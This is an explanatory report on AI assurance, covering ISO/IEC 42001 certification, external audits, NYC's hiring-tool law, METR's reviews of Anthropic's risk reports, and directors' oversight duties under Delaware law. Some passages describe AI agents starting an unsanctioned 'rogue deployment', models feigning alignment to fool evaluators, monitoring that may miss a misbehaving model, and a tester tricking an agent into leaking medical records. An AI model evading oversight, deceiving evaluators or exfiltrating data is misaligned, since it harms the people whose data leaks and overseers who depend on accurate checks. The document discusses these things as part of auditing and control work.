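3. They select controls. The standard lists 38 under nine objectives, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. The insurer can leave one out if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability.
4. Auditors from the certification firm review the documents and decide whether the insurer is ready for a full audit.
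5. The auditors visit to see whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview people, watch them work and examine a sample of records.
6. Someone at the firm who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years.
7. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit. They check only a sample of the listed controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*.
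8. Before the certificate expires, auditors examine the whole management system again.

The insurer must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it gets the certificate. For a minor failure, it only needs a correction plan that the certifier accepts. The overdue review of the vendor's February update might count as minor if the insurer had completed its other reviews on time.

The insurer also has to tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, but a new version of the vendor's model may not count as a major change. With an update every six weeks, the vendor would release about 26 versions during the three years.

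### Who checks the certifier

Any firm can issue a certificate, but an accredited certifier is one that an official body has confirmed is competent and impartial. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that BSI, the British standards body, was the first certifier that the UK's accreditation service approved for ISO/IEC 42001. Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers for the standard by September 2026.

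ISO (2025) published a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds requirements for AI to the general rules for certifiers, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists it among the conditions for accreditation in the United States. These are some of its main requirements, as NABCB reproduces them:

- Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in IT or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems.
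- Each auditor also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training and previous experience of auditing management systems.
- The certifier can't advise the client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't carry out the client's internal audits.
- The certifier can't outsource the audit.
- If the client withholds confidential material, such as source code, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead.

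One year of experience is probably enough to check whether the insurer tested an update, but not to judge whether the test was good. Until the end of 2027, the leader of an audit team can count past information security audits in place of AI audits. This is a sensible compromise for a new standard, but some early certificates will come from auditors who are still learning.

The ban on advising clients removes one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees. A strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. Under the rules, certifiers must not let commercial pressure affect their decisions, and accreditation bodies check how certifiers manage that pressure.

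A buyer may also struggle to tell a good certificate from a worthless one. The Cloud Security Alliance describes "undeniable confusion" about the difference between accredited and unaccredited certificates. There is a global database, but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). The simplest check is to ask the certifier, which normally has to confirm a certificate's status and scope on request.

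### What the certificate attests

An accredited certificate means that auditors found the company had a management system that met the standard within a stated scope, and that staff were following it in the work and records the auditors sampled. Auditors also have to consider whether the system is effective and whether the company has achieved its objectives for the system.

The certificate does not show that a particular AI system is safe or accurate, or that the board would stop a harmful one. It must state that it does not authorise product labelling. NABCB's checklist describes the audit as "not a legal compliance audit", although auditors consider whether the management system can help the company obey the law.

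A certificate's scope can be narrow even at a very large company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four named AI services. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. That result is reassuring for customers of those four services, but it is not evidence about Amazon's other uses of AI.

Suprema, a South Korean company, makes devices that unlock doors by recognising faces and fingerprints. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that the company's certificate covers the AI in several products. But the standard behind the certificate covers how a company governs AI, not how well each product performs. A hospital that wanted to know how often a device would lock out a nurse would still have to ask for test results or run its own trial.

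### A valid certificate and 990 wrong refusals

The insurer made an estimated 990 wrong refusals from January to March, nearly three times what the board's limit allowed, but could still get a valid certificate.

The easiest way would be for the insurer to seek certification only for the tool that sorts post. It would have to include all of that tool's significant risks, and its contract with the certifier would forbid it from implying that the certificate covered anything else. But few patients who saw the certificate on the insurer's website would ask to read its scope.

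The insurer could also pass honestly with the claims system in scope. Its internal auditors found the errors, its managers reported them to the board, and the risk committee ordered staff to assess the worst-affected claims by hand. A management system is supposed to produce this kind of response, so a certifier would have good reason to approve it, even though the insurer would still not have paid the patients whose claims it had already refused.

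Suppose the certifier's auditors picked 20 refusals at random and found that a reviewer had confirmed each one, as the procedure required. If they had reassessed the claims themselves, they would have had about an 84% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. But they came to check whether staff followed the procedure, and might not know enough about medical claims to reassess them.

The result depends heavily on the insurer's objectives. If one of them is to keep wrong refusals under 3%, the auditors should notice that the insurer has failed. If the objectives are to pay claims within three days and answer appeals on time, the insurer has probably met both. A company that sets a demanding target therefore makes its certificate more informative but harder to get, and customers who look only for the certificate won't reward the company for doing so.

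### The EU's quality-management requirement

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. If the insurer's claims system counted as high-risk, the vendor would normally have this duty. It would need written procedures for testing, managing data, controlling changes, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. It would also have to state which managers and staff were responsible for each.

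These duties overlap with ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard gives a company more freedom to decide what its management system is for. Under the AI Act, the management system has to ensure that the developer meets the Act's requirements, which protect people's health, safety and rights, so a developer couldn't satisfy the Act by setting an easy target for customer service.

However, the Act lets developers assess their own quality-management systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, apart from biometrics. ISO certification is voluntary, unlike the Act's requirement, but it involves an independent audit.

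European standards bodies are writing a more detailed standard for Article 17. They released a draft, prEN 18286, in November 2025, according to the testing firm Nemko. It will become a harmonised standard once it is final and the European Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities will then presume that a developer who follows it meets the parts of the Act it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption.

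### Testing agents under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, from a company founded to insure them. It sets control objectives that an auditor can check. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* cites one of these, B006, which is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The standard does not specify how to do this. For the insurer's document-collecting agent, one method would be to limit whom it may email.

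Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, a professional body for accountants. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security. It also includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. For example, a tester could try to trick the insurer's agent into sending medical records to a stranger, which would reveal more about the agent than reading the insurer's policy would.

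But the tests cover only what the company and its assessor agree to include. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if an assessment leaves out major risks. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards for assessors. However, her warning could also apply to her firm's work.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Article 17 | AIUC-1 |
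|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Developers of high-risk systems | Companies that build or offer AI agents |
| What it covers | The management system, within a chosen scope | Quality management for high-risk systems | Control objectives for agents, with technical tests |
| Who checks | A certifier, preferably an accredited one | Often the developer itself | An outside assessor |
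| How often | At least once a year | The developer must keep the system working | Tests every quarter |
| Status | Voluntary, with certificates available | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary, with certificates available |

### What buyers gain

Supporters of certification argue that it sets the same minimum for every company. BSI said ISO/IEC 42006 would help avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors, as Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit. Certification also makes companies create records. A small vendor that had never listed its AI systems or named their owners would have to do both, and an investigator could use those records after an accident.

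A certificate can also save time. If 200 insurers use the same vendor, one certifier can check who approves the vendor's updates for all of them, and the insurers can spend their time testing the system on their own claims.

Some companies claim that a certificate does much more. In a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group said its certification lets clients "entirely bypass" months-long vendor reviews. A buyer who skipped the review would know that Aventra had procedures for managing AI, but not whether its software worked or what would happen to the buyer's data under the contract.

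The press release also puts the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400. By comparison, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* counted 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, at the end of 2025. If Aventra's figure is roughly right, a buyer who insisted on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would exclude almost every vendor, including many good ones.

### Committees that change nothing

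Critics object that certification rewards paperwork. In their August 2026 review, Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation "the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability". They also warn about committees that meet but have no record of changing a decision, and this warning applies to certified companies too.

An auditor can easily confirm that the insurer has a risk committee, that its members are qualified and that it met four times last year. Confirming that the committee would stop a profitable system is much harder. Even if the committee has never refused a proposal, it may have deterred managers from bringing bad ones.

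The auditor could look for decisions where the committee changed something, such as its order to assess claims by hand. If she found none, she could ask for proposals that managers had withdrawn or rewritten before a meeting. But a company doesn't fail the audit just because its committee has never rejected a proposal.

Chaturvedi and colleagues say the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Older standards have a longer record.

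### What happened under older standards

The most encouraging evidence comes from workplace safety. In a 2024 article, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used government injury data to compare US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety-management standard, with similar uncertified ones. Certified workplaces tended to be safer even before certification, which then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. A buyer who chose a certified supplier would therefore, on average, have chosen a safer one.

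Results for quality management are more mixed. Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster, but their total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 was not designed to prevent injuries, so this result is a reason not to expect a certificate to improve things outside its subject.

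Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,700 US facilities and found that those which joined ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, complied better with air-pollution law. But Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that the official procedures were often remote from employees' daily work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this was, but the average improvement across thousands of US facilities could still include many where certification changed little.

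None of these studies randomly assigned companies to get certified, so managers who were already planning improvements may explain part of the benefits. The findings also may not carry over to AI. Employers lose money when workers are injured, and government inspectors already watched the facilities in the air-pollution study. But an insurer saves money when a claim is wrongly refused, and nobody outside the company routinely counts these refusals. Certification may do less where a company has neither a financial reason to reduce the harm nor a regulator measuring it.

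### Certified implants and a certified factory

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality-management system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold breast implants across Europe and secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Between November 1998 and January 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits but never examined the manufacturer's business records or had the implants inspected. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

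In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. Without unannounced visits, the company knew when to hide the evidence, so a certifier could follow the usual procedure and still miss the fraud.

In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the audit should still have identified the barred windows and locked exits.

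These cases are extreme and don't show how often certifiers miss serious problems. They do suggest that auditors should examine the product or workplace as well as the documents, and should sometimes arrive without warning. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

Certifiers of AI management systems normally arrange visits in advance, though they too can make unannounced ones, for example to investigate a complaint. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* says the certifier will agree with clients beforehand on the dates, the audit team and the parts of the business to be audited. The insurer could ask for one visit without notice, on an ordinary working day when its four reviewers have a full queue of refusals, and ask the auditors to time how long the reviewers spend on each claim.

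## What external auditors can find out

Certification is only one kind of external audit. The fictional insurer's board could also ask an outside auditor to check whether the four case reviewers read the claims, or whether the claims system treats some patients worse than others. The auditor would need different access for each question.

### Documents, practice and the AI system

The table shows what an auditor could examine at the insurer. The findings are invented.

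| | Documents | Practice | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the insurer written down who may do what? | Do staff follow the procedure, and does it work? | Are the system's recommendations right? |
| Access needed | The approval record, ownership register, policies and minutes | Staff, complete logs and the freedom to choose which cases to examine | A way to run test claims through the version in use, and preferably the vendor's own test results |
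| Example of a finding | The approval covers January's version, but the register lists March's. | Reviewers confirmed half of the refusals in under a minute. | The system refuses more claims when the auditor changes only the name of the hospital. |
| Who usually sees the result | Managers, the board and sometimes customers | The board, and a regulator if it asks | The vendor, and the insurer if the contract allows it |

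Auditing documents is quick and cheap, and can still find mistakes. The nonprofit evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". But an auditor who reads only documents depends on what the company chose to write down.

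For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI explained how they used and monitored AI internally. They also let METR test their most capable internal models and read the reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. Tests of the models alone could have shown what the agents were able to do, but METR also needed to know about the companies' practices to judge whether anyone there was likely to notice.

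Even a test of an AI system may rely heavily on evidence from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

The vendor owns the model, so an outside auditor can run test claims only if the insurer's contract allows it. Otherwise, the auditor can examine only the recommendations the insurer already has.

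### A clean sample of 60 refusals

Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the 4,000 refusals that the system recommends in a month and finds that a reviewer checked all 60. She can't conclude from this sample that reviewers check every refusal.

If 5% of refusals had gone unchecked, each one she picked would have had a 95% chance of having been checked. The chance of picking 60 checked refusals in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%. But 5% of 4,000 is 200, so up to about 200 refusals a month could still be going unchecked.

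If the sample contains no failures, dividing three by its size gives a quick estimate of this figure. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, or 40 refusals a month, she would need a sample of about 300 refusals.

The auditor also has to choose the 60 at random from a complete list. The calculation no longer works if Marsh picks them. The reviewers' log is incomplete because it leaves out any refusal that bypassed the reviewers, so she should start from the letters that the insurer sent to patients.

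For this question she may not need a sample. Software could compare every refusal letter with the log in a few minutes and list those without a reviewer's confirmation. She could then spend her time checking whether the reviewers were right, which software can't easily do.

The clean sample doesn't show how carefully the reviewers worked, because the log records the same thing, a name and a time, whether the reviewer read the hospital's letter or clicked "confirm" after ten seconds. To find out whether the confirmed refusals were right, someone who understands medical claims would have to reassess 60 of them, which would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. If the insurer's own estimate of 8.7% is correct, that person should expect to find about five wrong ones. Five out of 60 is 8%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 18%. The auditor could tell the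 board that the insurer had probably broken its 3% limit, but not by how much.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

An auditor who finds a problem has to be free to report it. This is harder if the company being audited can replace the auditor or keep the report from anyone else.

Some of the best evidence on external auditing comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment there, described in a 2013 article, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new arrangement made such false reports much rarer, and the factories then polluted less.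 Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payments alone.

The insurer can't easily set up a central fund, but its audit committee can choose the auditor and agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Marsh should have no say in either, since the auditor will be examining her department.

Selling advice creates a different conflict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. An auditor in that position who upsets the client can lose much more than the audit fee. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Giving advice can also affect an auditor's judgement when little money is involved. A consultant who designed the insurer's review procedure would probably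 be slow to conclude that it didn't work.

METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. It still depends on the companies because it can examine their internal work only with their permission.

METR's freedom to publish has varied. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.1. The four companies in the early 2026 exercise had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove its own confidential information. Each could also withdraw silently before approving any disclosure, so if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings, the public might never have known.

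METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to resist, though it stands by its conclusions. The insurer could reduce similar pressure on its auditor by agreeing before the audit starts that the auditor may publish a summary without patients' details and say whether the insurer removed anything else.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

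New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law on AI audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. As a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination apply.

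In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites in October and November 2023. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers. They found 18 employers with published audits (5%) and 13 with notices to applicants (3%), and 11 employers had both.

The researchers couldn't conclude that any of the other 373 employers broke the law by not publishing an audit. The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, if two employers use the same software, one might give its score 40% of the weight and split the rest equally between an interview and a written test, while the other gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. The first employer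 needs an audit, but the second needs one only if the score can overrule the other factors. Applicants can't see these weights, and recruiters might not follow them.

The law therefore lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and gives outsiders no formal way to challenge their decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If the public can't find an employer's audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the public can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

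The audits the researchers found mostly had good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a related study, people who work in auditing said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This would be rational for an employer with a bad result, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination, while breaking Local Law 144 costs $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Published audits therefore probably show better results than the average audit.

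The study is limited because it mostly covered employers that hire Cornell University graduates and took place only a few months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

Two audits of the same tool could also reach different results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers' auditors often can't see the vendor's training data or how the model works, and the law places no duty on vendors.

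In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of his recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

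The comptroller's result shows that a determined examiner can find more than the city did, even under the current law. But the city relied mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain. Employers that say nothing are now the hardest to investigate, so it would help to require every employer with a hiring tool to register it. An employer that thought the law didn't cover its tool would have to explain why, and an inspector could check some of these explanations each year.

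### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than New York's employers by letting an outside group criticise its account of the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated misalignment risk in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

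Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all contexts without anyone having noticed. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had seen more for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in the spring, for which Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

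Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These conclusions are compatible. An auditor could find both that the insurer had lost little money to fraud because its payments were small and that its fraud checks didn't work. The insurer would be safe only until its payments grew. Anthropic's models are becoming more capable, so a reassurance that depends on their limits won't last either. That makes METR's other finding more useful than its agreement with Anthropic.

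The public also saw less than METR did, because Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and improved a method. Readers of the review still can't check METR's opinion of the monitoring against the missing examples.

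METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is a more thorough examination of a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR's staff saw a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive confidential data. They agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

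METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it was and wasn't able to discuss.

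*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of the public version missed. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private wording.

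Giving an auditor more access can leave the public less able to check the auditor's conclusions, because more of the evidence behind them is secret. A second auditor with the same access would help. If both auditors independently reached the same conclusion, the public would have less reason to worry about the evidence it couldn't see.

### Who may audit a frontier AI company

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the accord doesn't define who qualifies. Desai objects that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

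Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits and would probably benefit from these rules, because an established firm can meet formal requirements more easily than a small research group can. Her argument is still sound, and she acknowledges that experience in assurance doesn't qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system. She also warns that audits could become too expensive for small developers.

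Anthropic puts more weight on technical knowledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also says they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. How far readers can rely on Accenture's findings depends partly on how much it earns from helping other businesses use Anthropic's models.

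SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them.

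The last point is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its supervisors. Gyges was writing in September, though, and METR has since published two reviews that criticised Anthropic on important points. Close ties don't seem to have stopped METR from criticising the company so far, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been harsher without them.

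A mixed team would address some of these objections. An accountant could check whether Anthropic's list of incidents was complete, and a researcher could test whether its monitoring caught a misbehaving model. They could also question each other's conclusions, which is harder when everyone on a team has the same training and friends.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon write some of the rules themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. It appears to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

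Such a body could quickly settle some of the questions Desai raises, and its founders know more than almost anyone about how advanced models fail. If every company's auditor had to answer the same questions, readers could compare the results. But the companies being audited would also control the standard, and could leave out the requirements they found most awkward, such as an auditor's right to publish without their consent.

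American accountants had a similar arrangement until Enron collapsed, with the profession largely setting and policing its own rules for auditing public companies. In 2002 Congress created a separate board to inspect audit firms, placed it under a federal regulator, and banned the firms from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audited. The AI companies could adopt the ban on advice now and let people from outside the industry appoint most of the new body's directors. They have little time to influence what auditors do, since Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

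## When directors are liable for failed oversight

An external auditor could tell the fictional insurer's directors that the company had probably exceeded their limit on wrong refusals. If the directors did nothing and the company later paid a large fine, its shareholders might ask a court to make the directors repay the money.

The shareholders would rely on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system and respond to the warnings it produces. The most influential rulings on this duty come from the US state of Delaware. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, are Delaware corporations, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. Delaware's rules on directors' duties apply to these companies wherever their offices are.

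Directors owe this duty to the company, so any money they pay goes to the company. The insurer's patients would have to sue the insurer themselves. A board is unlikely to sue its own members, so shareholders usually bring the claim on the company's behalf. They first have to show that the board can't decide fairly whether to sue, for example because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Many cases end at this stage, before anyone has testified.

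### Four rulings that shaped the duty

Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million over accusations that it had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. In 1996 William Allen, who led Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit. He wrote that directors could be liable if they never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignored its reports. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

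In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that both routes require bad faith, which means the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A director who skims a report and misses an alarming figure may be careless, but even extreme carelessness isn't enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products killed three people in a listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's managers had received warnings about food safety, but its board had no committee for the subject and received no regular reports on it. The company argued that it had followed some food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because directors have to make their own effort to monitor a risk central to the business.

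In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area. If Helen Marsh is senior enough to count as an officer, she has to act on signs that the claims system is breaking the law, but she doesn't have to look for fraud in the insurer's investments.

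### Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots. Shareholders sued over the crashes, and sued again after part of another 737 MAX blew off in flight in January 2024. The table compares the oversight the board had in place each time, according to Judge Morgan Zurn's rulings in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) and *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

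| | Before the crashes | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety. | A safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. |
| Board meetings | The board often met without discussing safety. | The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. |
| Reports | Managers chose what to report, and wrote mostly about production and costs. | Directors regularly received reports on accidents, defects, suppliers and record-keeping. |
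| Employees' concerns | The internal group that handled safety complaints had no link to the board. | Directors received updates on a confidential reporting programme. |
| Response | The board held its first call 25 days after the first crash, and attendance was optional. | The safety committee met within a day. |
| Ruling | The claim against the directors could proceed. | Zurn dismissed the case. |

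In September 2021 Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both routes to liability. Some of the strongest evidence came from the directors' own emails. Shortly after the second crash, one director proposed spending an entire board meeting on quality, which suggested that the directors knew what they had neglected. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million before trial, and the company agreed to create the safety committee and appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

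The part that blew off in 2024 was a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. Workers had removed its four bolts to repair some rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back or recording their removal. Eight people had minor injuries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later audited Boeing and alleged 97 breaches of FAA requirements.

This time the shareholders couldn't argue that the board had no reporting system. They argued instead that it had ignored dozens of warnings, and filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts from its own reports. Zurn rejected these in August 2026 for several reasons:

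- Reports that the workforce was inexperienced, or that suppliers' parts needed repairs, described ordinary risks of making aircraft.
- Two reports mentioned formal notices from the FAA, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knew what the notices were about.
- Employees kept wrongly certifying work as complete, but managers had studied the causes and retrained staff.
- Reports of debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools had no clear connection to the missing bolts.

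Directors are liable for ignoring a warning only if it reached them, made the need to act obvious, and concerned something close to what later went wrong. They must also have ignored it consciously. A bad outcome doesn't prove any of this, because directors can take a risk seriously and still fail to prevent an accident.

Zurn worried that shareholders were turning thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". The concern is reasonable, since directors who could be liable for every frank report would soon ask for fewer of them. Her point about the FAA notices is more troubling. An attentive director who learned that the regulator had sent formal notices would surely ask what they said, but under this ruling, asking could leave that director more exposed to liability.

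### Business risks and broken laws

Delaware courts give directors much more freedom over business risks than over breaches of the law. Boeing's directors could decide how many aircraft to build each month, even if an ambitious target made mistakes more likely, but they couldn't ignore a safety regulation to avoid slowing production.

Judges make this distinction partly because of hindsight. After an accident, almost any risk looks foolish, and a judge can't easily tell whether taking it was sensible at the time. A statute gives the judge a firmer standard for assessing the directors' decision. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling in which the judge wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though an extreme case conceivably might.

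The insurer faces both kinds of risk. If it carefully examines every claim and still makes some mistakes, the number of mistakes is mainly a business risk. But if state law requires a doctor to review every refusal on medical grounds and the insurer employs no doctors, the directors can't set an acceptable number of unreviewed refusals.

This limits how far the duty applies to AI. An AI system can be inaccurate, or a new model can help people commit crimes, without its developer breaking any law. Directors who knowingly accepted such a risk would have a good defence in Delaware, however serious the harm. Each new law on AI narrows that defence by requiring something that was previously left to the directors' judgment.

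### Three boards and the same fine

Suppose the insurer is a Delaware company and has to pay $40 million because of its claims system. Whether its directors are liable would depend on what they had done beforehand. The three boards below are invented.

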